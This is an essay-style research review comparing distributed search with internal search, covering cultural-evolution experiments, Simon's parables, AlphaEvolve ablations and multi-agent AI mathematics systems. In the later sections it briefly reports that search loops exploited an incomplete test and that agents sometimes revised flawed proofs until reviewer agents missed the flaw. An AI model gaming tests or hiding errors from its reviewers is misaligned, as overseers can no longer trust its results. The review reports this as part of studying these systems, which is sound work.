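A review of such experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, states that "all that is needed is selective copying of successful solutions" for culture to accumulate. That describes well how the populations kept gnome sort, but someone had to find it before others could copy it.

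Groups can also know more than their members have observed. In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) argue that a chain of people can carry out a form of Bayesian inference together. Suppose ten people each toss the same coin ten times and add their results to a total that they pass along. The last person's estimate of the chance of heads rests on a hundred tosses, so its typical error is about 5 percentage points instead of the 16 she would expect from her own ten. She only has to add her results to the total, but she still has to interpret it to make the estimate.

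### Hunches as a kind of search

Most students in the wheel experiment could not explain why a good wheel was good, but they did not move the weights at random. They often put the centre of mass at the axle or above and in front of it, which gives the wheel a better start. Derex and his colleagues attributed this to sensible intuitions about motion, which they said had certainly sped up the improvement.

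A student can change one weight in 44 ways from any arrangement, because each of the four weights has 11 other positions. Suppose she inherits two wheels that differ only in the position of the top weight. The wheel with that weight in position 3 reached 132 metres per hour, and the one with it in position 5 reached 138. If she then tries position 7 because she expects it to be faster than the other changes, she has done a small internal search. Her prediction, *m*(*x*), might be no more than "further out seems better", and it might be wrong for the other three weights, but it would still lead her to skip most of the 44 changes.

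She might also have moved the weight out of habit, repeating what worked last time without considering anything else. We can't tell from the recorded speeds which of these happened. Answering Heyes's question about whether people reason about hidden forces wouldn't settle it either, since someone can compare options using patterns she has noticed, without any physics.

The students also did much of the selection. In the original chains, each student received the previous student's last two wheels, whether or not they were the best, and decided what to keep. Nobody outside the chain discarded the slow wheels. The students were like masons in the river towns who both proposed bridges and judged which to copy.

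To find out how much the students' hunches mattered, researchers would need to compare the students with a computer that changes the weights at random and keeps whatever works. The computer might do fairly well, because the problem is small. A chain of five students had 25 trials, and the best of 25 random arrangements will on average beat about 96% of the 20,736 possibilities. How close that arrangement would come to 154 metres per hour depends on how the speeds are spread. Without this comparison, the improvement across a chain does not prove that anyone was thinking ahead.

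In an earlier experiment, reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared humans with simple learning bots at producing virtual artefacts on a computer. They found that human reasoning was important for producing innovations. Groups also made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could make in the same time, especially when the groups were large and only partly connected. The finding that reasoning helps is worth taking seriously because Derex and Boyd are among the researchers who most doubt that technology requires understanding.

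These experiments support the claim that a group can produce something better than any member could explain or would probably have made alone. They give little support to the claim that members can do without internal search, because every participant had a human mind. Even the basket makers in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, some of whom had no teacher or example, could probably plan a basket because they could predict what their materials would do. The researchers attributed both the first baskets and the later improvements to causal reasoning.

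The wheel is also an easier kind of problem than many inventions. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex distinguishes improving a technology that uses known effects from finding new effects to use. A spear-thrower works by leverage, and people can improve one by changing its length or weight. But no series of such changes turns it into a bow, which also stores energy in bent wood. The students in Lille had four sliders with 12 positions each, so they could only improve the wheel they were given. Högberg and colleagues criticize the design for this, because an experiment that leaves no room for invention cannot test how people invent.

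## Which problems resist search by trial and selection?

The students in Lille could improve their wheel because a partly good arrangement usually rolled a little faster than a bad one. In many problems, a partly right answer does no better than a wrong one. The amount of trial and error a problem takes depends on how good the guesses are and how soon the searcher learns that a guess was right. Quick feedback can often make up for poor guesses, and vice versa.

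### A safe with ten dials

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who guesses whole combinations at random would need 10²⁰ guesses on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting, she can work on one dial at a time, making about 100 random guesses per dial and about 1,000 in all.

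Now suppose she knows the owner well enough to guess each setting correctly half the time. Without clicks, she gets all ten right once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) attempts on average. With clicks, she needs about two guesses per dial.

| Expected number of guesses | No feedback until all ten dials are right | A click after each right setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, right 1% of the time | 10²⁰ | 1,000 |
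| Informed guesses, right 50% of the time | 1,024 | 20 |

If a guesser has a chance *q* of getting each of *n* steps right, the expected number of guesses is (1/*q*)ⁿ with feedback only at the end and *n*/*q* with feedback after each step.

Knowing the owner helps about as much as hearing the clicks, since either one reduces 10²⁰ guesses to about a thousand. The combination takes about 66 bits to specify, using the measure Yudkowsky applied to scientific hypotheses. The informed thief starts with 56 of those bits and has to find only the other ten by trial and error.

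A guess in the middle column sets all ten dials, while a guess in the last column sets only one. If each dial setting counts as one guess, the informed thief without clicks makes 10,240 guesses. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for a language model that writes a string one symbol at a time in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their model chooses between two equally likely symbols at each of *D* places, and only one string is acceptable. On average, it must produce 2ᴰ × *D* symbols if a checker looks only at finished strings, and 2*D* if a perfect checker rejects each wrong symbol at once. For a string of ten symbols, those averages are 10,240 and 20.

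The table assumes that each dial has one right setting, that the clicks are never wrong, and that success on one dial does not affect the chance of success on another. It also assumes that every guess is independent of earlier ones. But Simon's thief remembers which settings she has tried, so she needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Independence matters more for the informed thief. She might be right half the time because she knows five of the settings and firmly believes wrong numbers for the other five. Without clicks to show her which beliefs are wrong, she would never open the safe, and a thousand friends with the same beliefs would not help.

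Checking each step helps real AI systems much less than the table suggests. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested an agent on TauBench, where AI agents handle customers' requests. The agent succeeded 48.7% of the time when it acted on its first idea at each step, and 55.7% of the time when a language model chose among nine ideas at each step. If every task had ten steps and the table's assumptions held, the agent's first idea would be right about 93% of the time, and nine ideas with a perfect checker would raise its success rate to almost 100%. So the nine ideas probably shared many mistakes, or the checker often failed to recognise a good one.

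### Why a million thieves are no faster than a thousand

Suppose a thousand thieves have identical safes, each with ten dials of 100 settings. A dial clicks at its correct setting only if all the earlier dials are already correct, so the thieves have to solve them in order. If they all guess the first setting at random, the chance that they all miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Somebody almost certainly finds it in the first round, the others copy it, and they all move on to the second dial. They finish in about ten rounds, while a lone random guesser would need about a thousand.

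A million thieves would also need ten rounds, because the dials must be solved in order. *Serial depth* is the number of steps that must be done one after another because each needs the result of the last, and for this safe it is ten. If the dials clicked in any order, a hundred thieves could work on each dial, each trying a different setting, and they would finish in one round. If the dials did not click at all, a thousand thieves who split the combinations evenly would still have 10¹⁷ rounds of work.

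In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest designed a puzzle that has to be solved one step at a time. The only known shortcut requires the factors of a 616-digit number, and Rivest kept those factors secret. Without them, a solver has to square a number about 80 trillion times in a row. Each squaring starts from the previous result, so using a thousand computers instead of one would help very little. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years.

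If science is as serial as Barnett and Gillen believe, adding researchers will eventually stop speeding it up. The time a project takes also depends on how long each round lasts. Ten five-year medical trials run one after another take 50 years, compared with a minute for ten guesses at a dial. A researcher who can predict a trial's result well enough to skip it saves five years, which no number of extra colleagues could do if they had to wait for the result.

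### Two watchmakers

Simon also used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain how a search with no guidance can build something complicated. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora makes groups of ten parts that hold together, joins ten groups into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of those. When he answers a call, he loses only the group he is working on.

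Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call while either man is adding a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts without a call, and Simon calculated that he would succeed 44 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 groups for each watch, but he finishes nine out of ten groups without interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

That estimate is a little high. If we include parts in watches that fall apart, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000. At ten seconds a part, Hora needs just over three hours per watch and Tempus more than 6,000.

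Hora's advantage is that most of his unfinished work survives. Simon argued that evolution has the same advantage when simple parts combine by chance and some of the combinations are stable. The stable ones last long enough to become parts of something larger, although nothing is aiming at the larger thing. He did not take the numbers seriously as biology, but he thought the parable understated the savings, because the watch parts always come together in the right order. He thought that in problem solving, a recognisable sign of progress, such as a click from the safe, plays the same role as a stable group of parts.

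Lenski, who ran the twelve flasks of bacteria, also studied evolution in computer programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues bred small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for processing time. Programs earned extra time by performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the places where they match.

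EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations earned extra time, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though the second group tried more programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). No particular simpler operation was essential, since about a third of the populations still evolved EQU when the researchers stopped rewarding one or two at a time. Like Hora, these populations needed partial work that was worth keeping, but they could use many different pieces.

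### When the clicks are missing or false

Trial and error works for the thief with the faulty lock because the lock clicks reliably, each guess takes only a moment, and a wrong guess does no damage. A distributed search can fail on a problem that lacks any one of these advantages. The problem may offer no partial credit, or partial credit that misleads. Trials may be too slow or expensive, or the problem may allow only one attempt, with no way to undo a failure.

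Guesses at an encryption key get *no partial credit*, because a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish just as a completely wrong one does. The volunteer network distributed.net has spent decades searching for such keys by trying them one by one. According to its page *Project RC5*, the network found a 56-bit key in 250 days and a 64-bit key in 1,757 days. The 64-bit search had 331,252 participants, according to the announcement on the mailing list Information Security News. They tried nearly 16 billion billion keys, about 85% of the possibilities. In December 2002 the network began looking for a 72-bit key, which has 256 times as many possibilities, and it was still looking in late 2025.

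A single mind would do no better than distributed search unless it found a weakness in the code. Botta and colleagues prove that some problems are hard for every method. In their example, a language model holds a secret string, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Each extra symbol in the secret doubles the minimum number of questions. A problem can therefore resist distributed search without giving internal search any advantage.

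*Misleading partial credit* can be worse than none. Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A search that selected drugs for suppressing irregular beats would have selected these two, even though they increased deaths.

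Misleading credit can also make a searcher reject a necessary step. In one of Lenski's computer populations, a mutation cut a program's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. Only two programs ever had the harmful version, so selection nearly eliminated the line before it succeeded. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation.

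Developers of language models have a similar difficulty when they score unfinished work. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, a reward for the right final answer is hard to cheat but does not show which steps helped. A model that scores each step gives more information, but its scores can be biased, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that even small errors in such scores can add up over a long text. In one example, a program writes ones and zeros and should prefer ones, but the score always arrives one digit late. Both options for the next digit therefore have the same score, and the program chooses at random. The late score does show whether the previous digit was a good choice, so the program can still improve if it can go back and erase that digit. Rohatgi and colleagues propose this kind of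 backtracking as the remedy.

*Slow or costly trials* limit research on fusion power. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France. Under the project's 2024 schedule, it will first run on its intended fuel in 2039. Building reactors like this would give researchers only about one result per generation, so they rely heavily on calculation and smaller machines. Slow trials can also lead people to rely on faster but misleading measures of success. Doctors had judged the heart drugs by irregular heartbeats partly because a monitor shows these within a day, while counting deaths takes a large trial and many months.

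The engineers of the James Webb Space Telescope had *a single attempt*. After its launch in December 2021, the telescope had to unfold itself on the way to an orbit 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where nobody could repair it. NASA counted 344 items whose failure could have ended the mission. If the items fail independently, each needs a 99.97% chance of working to give the mission a 90% chance. A thief who can open the silent safe in about 1,024 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of opening it in one. Yudkowsky thinks that ensuring the safety of an AI much more capable than people is also a single-attempt problem, because if the first attempt goes badly enough, nobody will be left to make a second.

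### Who finds the easier problem?

NASA's engineers tested the James Webb telescope's parts separately and practised unfolding its sunshield on the ground, where they found repairable tears. Fusion researchers try out designs in simulations. Someone who favours distributed search can therefore reply that these problems are hard only as first stated. Simulation makes trials quick and failures harmless, and dividing a problem into parts makes it possible to reward a solution to each part. Many simple proposers may then be able to finish the work.

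Simon gave a reason to expect that many problems can be divided. He thought that most complex systems in nature are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts affect one another much less than the pieces inside each part do. His example is a well-insulated building, with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach almost the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. For a short time, somebody could therefore study each room as if the others did not exist.

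The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, called this assumption "a little optimistic". He pointed out that connections that cut across the parts can have effects that are hard to predict. At Tacoma Narrows, for example, the deck's movement changed the force of the wind on it.

Even when a problem can be divided well, someone or something has to find the division. Hora designed his watches from stable groups of parts, and Lenski's team chose which simpler operations to reward. Nobody makes these choices in nature, so evolution builds only what it can reach through stages that survive.

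A perfect check on each step would make search easy, but supplying that check can be as hard as solving the problem. Botta and colleagues note that a searcher with such a check can simply try every option at each step. But if a combination lock doesn't click when a dial is set correctly, a helper who could tell a thief that her first dial is right would already have to know part of the combination. Rohatgi and colleagues say that computing exact scores for unfinished work is typically intractable.

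A community might also discover a good division by trial and selection. The river towns could try different ways of dividing bridge-building among trades and copy the towns whose bridges lasted. Simon would probably not have seen a deep difference between this and what an engineer does. He thought human problem solving combined trial and error with selectivity, which comes from the results of trials and from past experience. But the towns would have to build whole bridges to find out whether the parts worked together, and on a new problem they would have little experience.

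Someone who understands how the parts affect one another can avoid most of these trials. If one of a bridge's thousand struts keeps buckling, replacing struts at random will take about a thousand tries to reach it. An engineer who works out which strut is carrying too much load can start with that one.

In March 2004, volunteers began pooling their computers to search for two messages with the same MD5 fingerprint, a short code that programs used to check whether a file had changed. In August, the mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced that they had found such messages by analysis, and the volunteers stopped. Wang's team had worked out how differences between two messages pass through the 64 steps of the MD5 calculation, which let them satisfy many of the conditions for a match separately. They built on weaknesses that other researchers had found over the previous decade,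 so no one person had to discover the whole method. But the people who found it had to predict how the calculation would behave, while the volunteers' computers searched without making such predictions.

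## In AI discovery systems, does the model or the loop around it do the searching?

Some AI systems combine the two approaches people took to MD5. A language model proposes solutions, drawing on what it has learned about mathematics and programming, and a program around it tests thousands of them and keeps the best. Google DeepMind introduced one such system, FunSearch, in 2023 and used it to find new mathematical constructions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, handles much longer programs and a wider range of problems.

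In these systems the language model is the proposer and the program around it is the outer loop. Researchers can estimate what each contributes by *ablation*, which means removing or weakening one part and measuring how much worse the system performs. They can also simplify the loop, use the freed compute for more attempts by the model, and compare the results with those of the full system.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

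The standard way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 ordinary multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that found a method of the same general kind that needs 48, which nobody had managed in the 56 years since Strassen's result.

A user starts AlphaEvolve with a working program, which can be very crude, and a test that gives any candidate program a score. The system then repeats five steps:

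1. It picks a program from a store of earlier candidates, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions and, if the user wishes, background such as a research paper.
3. A language model replies with a change to the chosen program, marking which lines to replace and what to put there.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the change and runs the test. Users can put quick, easy tests first, so that bad candidates cost little.
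5. It adds the new program and its score to the store.

Selection happens in the first step, when AlphaEvolve picks a program to improve and favours those with good scores. It also keeps some variety among the stored programs so that it doesn't use the whole budget on one idea.

The language model reads earlier attempts and their scores before it proposes anything, whereas a mutation happens without regard to what earlier mutations did. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the task is to improve an image-recognition program. The prompt contains a program that is right 79.6% of the time and the current one, which is right 86.2% of the time. The model replies that the current network has only three blocks, that a larger one could learn more complex features, and that a different training method generally works better. It then writes those changes. Like the engineer at her desk, it has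 given a prediction, *m*(*x*), before any test. As with the students and their wheel, we can't tell from the reply whether it compared several options or repeated advice that is common in its training data.

A third search happens inside the candidates. In the matrix problem, each candidate is a program that starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them until they describe a valid way to multiply matrices. For many other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gave each candidate a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The language model therefore often wrote programs to search for the answer instead of searching for it directly, while the loop searched for better programs.

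### Removing evolution

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on two problems, matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In the version without evolution, the model received the original starting program every time, so it could never build on an earlier improvement. This version did worse than the full system on both problems. On matrix multiplication, they also replaced the system's mixture of a larger and a smaller model with a single small one, and the results again got worse.

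Both the proposer and the loop therefore mattered, but we cannot tell from the ablations how much each contributed. The researchers averaged three runs of each version and plotted a combined score for several targets, which is enough to rank the versions but hard to interpret further. The version without evolution also had an especially hard task. The changes that led to the new matrix methods took 15 successive mutations, and a model that always starts from the beginning would have to make them all in one reply. The ablation therefore shows that AlphaEvolve needed to build on its own results, but not that it needed its particular way of choosing which results to build on.

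### Twenty dollars of attempts

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested the second point on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. They compared it with two much simpler methods, using a budget of $20 per problem for each method's use of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and judged each method by the best program it found.

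| Method | Does the model see earlier programs? | Do scores influence which ones it sees? | Problems on which it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | No | No | 4 of 9 |
| Sequential sampling | Yes | No | 6 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Yes | Yes | – |

In independent sampling, the model answers the same question repeatedly without seeing its earlier answers. In sequential sampling, it sees a random selection of earlier programs that ran without crashing, whether they scored well or badly. If choosing good parent programs were the main source of progress on these problems, sequential sampling should have done clearly worse than ShinkaEvolve, but it didn't. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests, where each method could try 50 programs per problem.

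Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of the expense, so a second run might have changed some of the results. The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions is an exception. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. They say that models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one.

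They also say that AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, that it was probably much higher than theirs, and that its users supplied more expert knowledge. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether its extra 155 spheres came from a better loop, more attempts or more help. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This makes it less likely that AlphaEvolve's loop has an irreplaceable component.

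### What an attempt costs

Most comparisons of this kind give each method the same number of candidate programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unfair, because an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and so uses many more tokens. The IBM Research group examined 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five problems, all with GPT-5 mini. An evolved candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, versus about 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. At typical rates within these ranges, 40 million tokens would produce about 1,500 evolved candidates or 8,000 independent ones.

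When evolution and independent sampling used the same number of tokens, evolution's best program was at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 pairs of system and problem, including one where it was slightly worse. In the other three pairs, it was 23% to 28% better.

All three of those pairs involve the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a shape so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the gap to Heilbronn's long path of improvement, along which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. In the terms of Simon's safe, the dials keep clicking. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On their version of Heilbronn, independent sampling scored 0.0334, while sequential sampling scored 0.0365 and equalled AlphaEvolve.

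A 5% margin can also be more important than it sounds. AlphaEvolve's improved packing of circles in a square raised the best known total from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of less than 0.1%. The margins might grow with a larger budget, too. Doubling the independent samples to 8,000 added nothing on circle packing and 1.4% on Heilbronn, while the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison ended. Oved and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds on evolution's advantage.

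How a system divides its budget also affects the result. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, compared many short runs with a few long ones. On a problem about scheduling work for language models, one system did best with four runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds, roughly the same total number of rounds. On a problem about sending data cheaply between computers, the system that came last with one run came first with forty. Single runs can therefore be misleading about which system is best, including Gideoni and colleagues' single runs of ShinkaEvolve.

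Independent sampling still needs an outer loop. The model generates thousands of programs without building on one another, and the loop tests them all and keeps the best one, so this is also a distributed search. On the data-sending problem, 38% of the independent samples returned an error instead of a score. Measuring what the model can do by itself would require looking at its first attempt, but these comparisons mostly report the best of many.

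### What people supply

Before either method starts, someone describes the problem, writes the test and decides what kind of candidate the system may propose. Gideoni and colleagues found that these decisions often mattered more than the choice of method.

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains hints from experts, such as that the circles should probably vary in size and that larger ones belong near the centre. With these hints, ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs, compared with one of three with a plainer prompt. If researchers compare two systems and only one has the hints, they may credit its loop with knowledge that a person typed into the prompt.

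Changing the problem made an even larger difference. In one problem from Fourier analysis, a branch of mathematics, the aim is to make a number as low as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that a program could consider a wider class of functions and improve them more easily. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. By rewriting the problem, people did a part of the search that the systems could not do within the old version.

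*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve also spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system towards valid solutions. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) call this the "hard problem" of science, as opposed to the "easy problem" of finding the best solution once someone has specified what counts as good. In their example, a program from the 1980s could work out the role of oxygen from two statements about mercury, but its designers had already chosen the relevant facts and decided that a gas could be part of a chemical compound. Antoine Lavoisier had to reach that view when most chemists in continental Europe did not think air took part in chemical reactions. Battleday and Gershman considered the hard problem beyond the algorithms of 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then,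 but people still set the problems in the comparisons above.

People also make mistakes when they write tests, and a loop finds these mistakes efficiently. One problem that Oved and colleagues studied was to schedule 300 database transactions in as little time as possible. The best program appeared to be five times as good as the baseline, but it had scheduled only three of the transactions, and the test didn't check for the rest. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, because the loop kept selecting programs that used it and giving them back to the model to refine. Once the researchers required a complete schedule, evolution's fivefold advantage over independent sampling fell to 2%.

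### Many agents on one theorem

AlphaEvolve needs a test that a computer can run, and many mathematical questions do not come with one. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which agents built on Gemini models divide up such questions. A project coordinator agrees on goals with a human mathematician and assigns each goal to another coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Reviewer agents then examine that coordinator's report, and the work counts as finished only when all of them approve.

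The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. This was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19%. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, entered the problems itself and did not show them to the developers.

The 29-point gain cannot be credited to teamwork alone, because the two systems also had different resources. The base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could run Python programs and had a strict token limit. The co-mathematician had no such limit, could work on a problem for up to 48 hours, and could use literature searches and Gemini Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning system. Zheng and colleagues compare the number of model calls in an attempt to that of a long programming session with an AI assistant, which is too rough an estimate to work out how well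 the base model would have done with the same resources.

Their examples suggest several causes. In a problem about geometric tilings, the system translated the central question into a form a standard logic program could solve, while the single models attempted a purely theoretical argument. In a problem about representation theory, the system looked up the exact wording of a theorem. One agent with the same tools might have done both. In a combinatorics problem, however, the improvement did come from having one agent check another's work. Reviewers caught logical errors like those the single models made, and the other agents eventually corrected them.

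Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who tried the system on an open question in group theory, benefited from the same kind of checking. One reviewer noticed a method that could prove the conjecture, and the agents wrote it up, but a reviewer then found a gap in the argument. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was clever and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The search was spread over several agents and a person, none of whom had the whole proof at the start.

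Most of the time, though, the system is closer to a committee whose chair directs the work than to the masons along the river. The project coordinator knows the overall goal and assigns parts of it to the agents. The agents also do the selecting, with language models judging what other language models have written, whereas in AlphaEvolve a separate program scores each candidate. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. They say this is fairly rare, but more rounds of review would not reliably fix it, because the revisions themselves hide the mistake.

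More elaborate organisation does not always help. Gideoni and colleagues also studied programs that search for good *scaffolds* (arrangements of calls to a language model) for solving problems from a mathematics competition. The scaffolds these programs found did worse on new problems than a very simple one, in which the model answers each question five or ten times and the most common answer is taken as the final answer.

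This was largely because the test was noisy. The programs typically evaluated each scaffold three times on about 30 questions. Based on the researchers' figures for how much scores vary, such an evaluation would typically be off by about two percentage points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the luckiest would score about five points too high, and a search that keeps the highest score would choose it. When the researchers tested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, even independent sampling found one that did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

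### A conversation inside one model

Some researchers think that a single model can contain something like a group of agents. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that these models learn to imitate a discussion among several people with different perspectives. For example, a model might suggest an approach, object to it and then answer the objection.

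The researchers measured how often models behaved conversationally in their reasoning. When they rewarded base models only for accuracy, the models began to do this more often. They also found that after training on examples with a conversational structure, models improved at reasoning considerably faster than models trained on examples that read like a monologue.

The second result suggests that the conversational form itself matters, because models trained on monologues also had examples of reasoning to imitate. But it does not show that the model contains a distributed search. One network writes every voice in the discussion, with all the earlier text available to each, and the same network selects the answer before anyone else tests it. In this report's terms, this is an internal search written out as a conversation.

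The difference matters because all of the voices may share the model's false beliefs. The conversation might also help simply because a model that objects to its own steps goes back and checks them. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing conversations with monologues of equal length that contain as much checking. They could also measure how often the voices start from different solutions and whether the model settles on the correct one.

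### How the balance has moved

The proposer already mattered more in AlphaEvolve than in its predecessor, FunSearch. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models and gained nothing from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and improves as its models do. If both systems had worked on the same problem, a thousandfold drop in samples would correspond to about ten bits of guidance.

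However, better models were only one of the changes. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more information, and it can use about 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate, while FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve therefore makes fewer proposals, and the candidate programs now do some of the searching.

The comparisons from 2026 suggest that the shift has continued. On many problems, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini can write a program from scratch that is almost as good as one produced by many rounds of evolution, provided enough of their attempts are tested. But these studies used different problems and controls from Novikov and colleagues' ablations, so they do not directly measure whether evolution has become less valuable. When Oved and colleagues repeated the Heilbronn and circle packing tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, they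 found the same split between the two, but the size of evolution's advantage changed with a third model. Measuring a decline directly would require running the same problems with and without evolution on several generations of models.

A stronger proposer is also not always the best use of a fixed computing budget. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) compared models in evolutionary searches, accounting for the computation each one used. Most of the differences among sufficiently capable models disappeared, so a weaker model that uses less computation per attempt can do about as well as a stronger one by making more attempts. Dividing the budget better among parallel searches also improved the best average scores by 12.3%, with the same model and prompt.

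Recent models still gain from changes to the programs around them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search for better scaffolds around Claude Opus 5.5, with the model left unchanged. On two sets of programming problems that the search had not used, the success rate rose from 70% to 78% and from 72% to 78%, so the first scaffold had evidently limited what the model could do.

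Evolution still has a clear advantage on problems like Heilbronn, where small improvements accumulate over many rounds. On the others, the model now does enough of the search within each attempt that the loop can often just test the results and keep the best. In the co-mathematician, models also write the plans, divide the work and judge the proofs. Its outer loop consists largely of the same kind of model that makes the proposals, so the distinction between model and loop no longer separates two different kinds of system.

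## Could AI research be organised like a scientific community, and would it stay that way?

In the AI co-mathematician, one coordinator hands out the work, whereas members of a scientific community choose their own problems, use methods that their colleagues may distrust, and often learn of one another's results only after the work is done. Several writers have proposed organising AI more like a scientific community, though they disagree about what its members should be.

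### Services, collectives and diverse teams

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many AI services, each with a limited task, could together do whatever a single general agent could. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes some of Drexler's examples, such as interpreting people's requests, suggesting ways to carry them out, and testing and monitoring other systems. Developing new services would be another service, so AI could speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself. A town that wanted a bridge could buy flood forecasts from one service, drawings from a second and load calculations from a third, and none of the three would need the goal of getting people across the river.

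Drexler later described a way to organise larger projects, which he called an *open agency*. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the plan that people choose. If the project is a bridge, for example, the system that builds it neither designs it nor chooses the design.

*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) describes a different kind of group, whose members can each do general work and may start out as identical copies. Ngo expected such groups because anyone who trains one generally capable AI will want to copy it many times to get more work done, and copies that share what they learn will do better still. The town's forty AI engineers could each forecast floods, draw or calculate, and swap jobs when the project changed. They would not have been adjusted to work together by a single training process, as the parts of a single AI are.

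The line between one AI and many can be hard to draw. A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested a thought experiment in which someone cuts every cable between two halves of a system. If both halves still steer towards outcomes, the system contained at least two agents. Ngo's collective contains at least two agents by this test, because half of the engineers could carry on designing bridges. A set of narrow services might not, because the half that forecasts floods would have nobody to send its forecasts to.

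Singer and Garzino Demo want the agents to differ from one another. They claim that diverse teams consider more hypotheses, keep unpopular ideas alive long enough to test them, and let some members take risks while others stay cautious. Developers could make agents differ by adding randomness to their output or by giving them different instructions, training data or designs. The agents could then work as equals, under a manager, or in an "ecosystem" of separate groups that publish results, review one another and compete for grants.

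By this standard, many systems with several parts do not count as diverse. In a *mixture of experts*, a common design for language models, each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. But developers train all these "experts" together on one objective, so Singer and Garzino Demo expect them to share blind spots. They expect the same of a model told to criticise its own reasoning.

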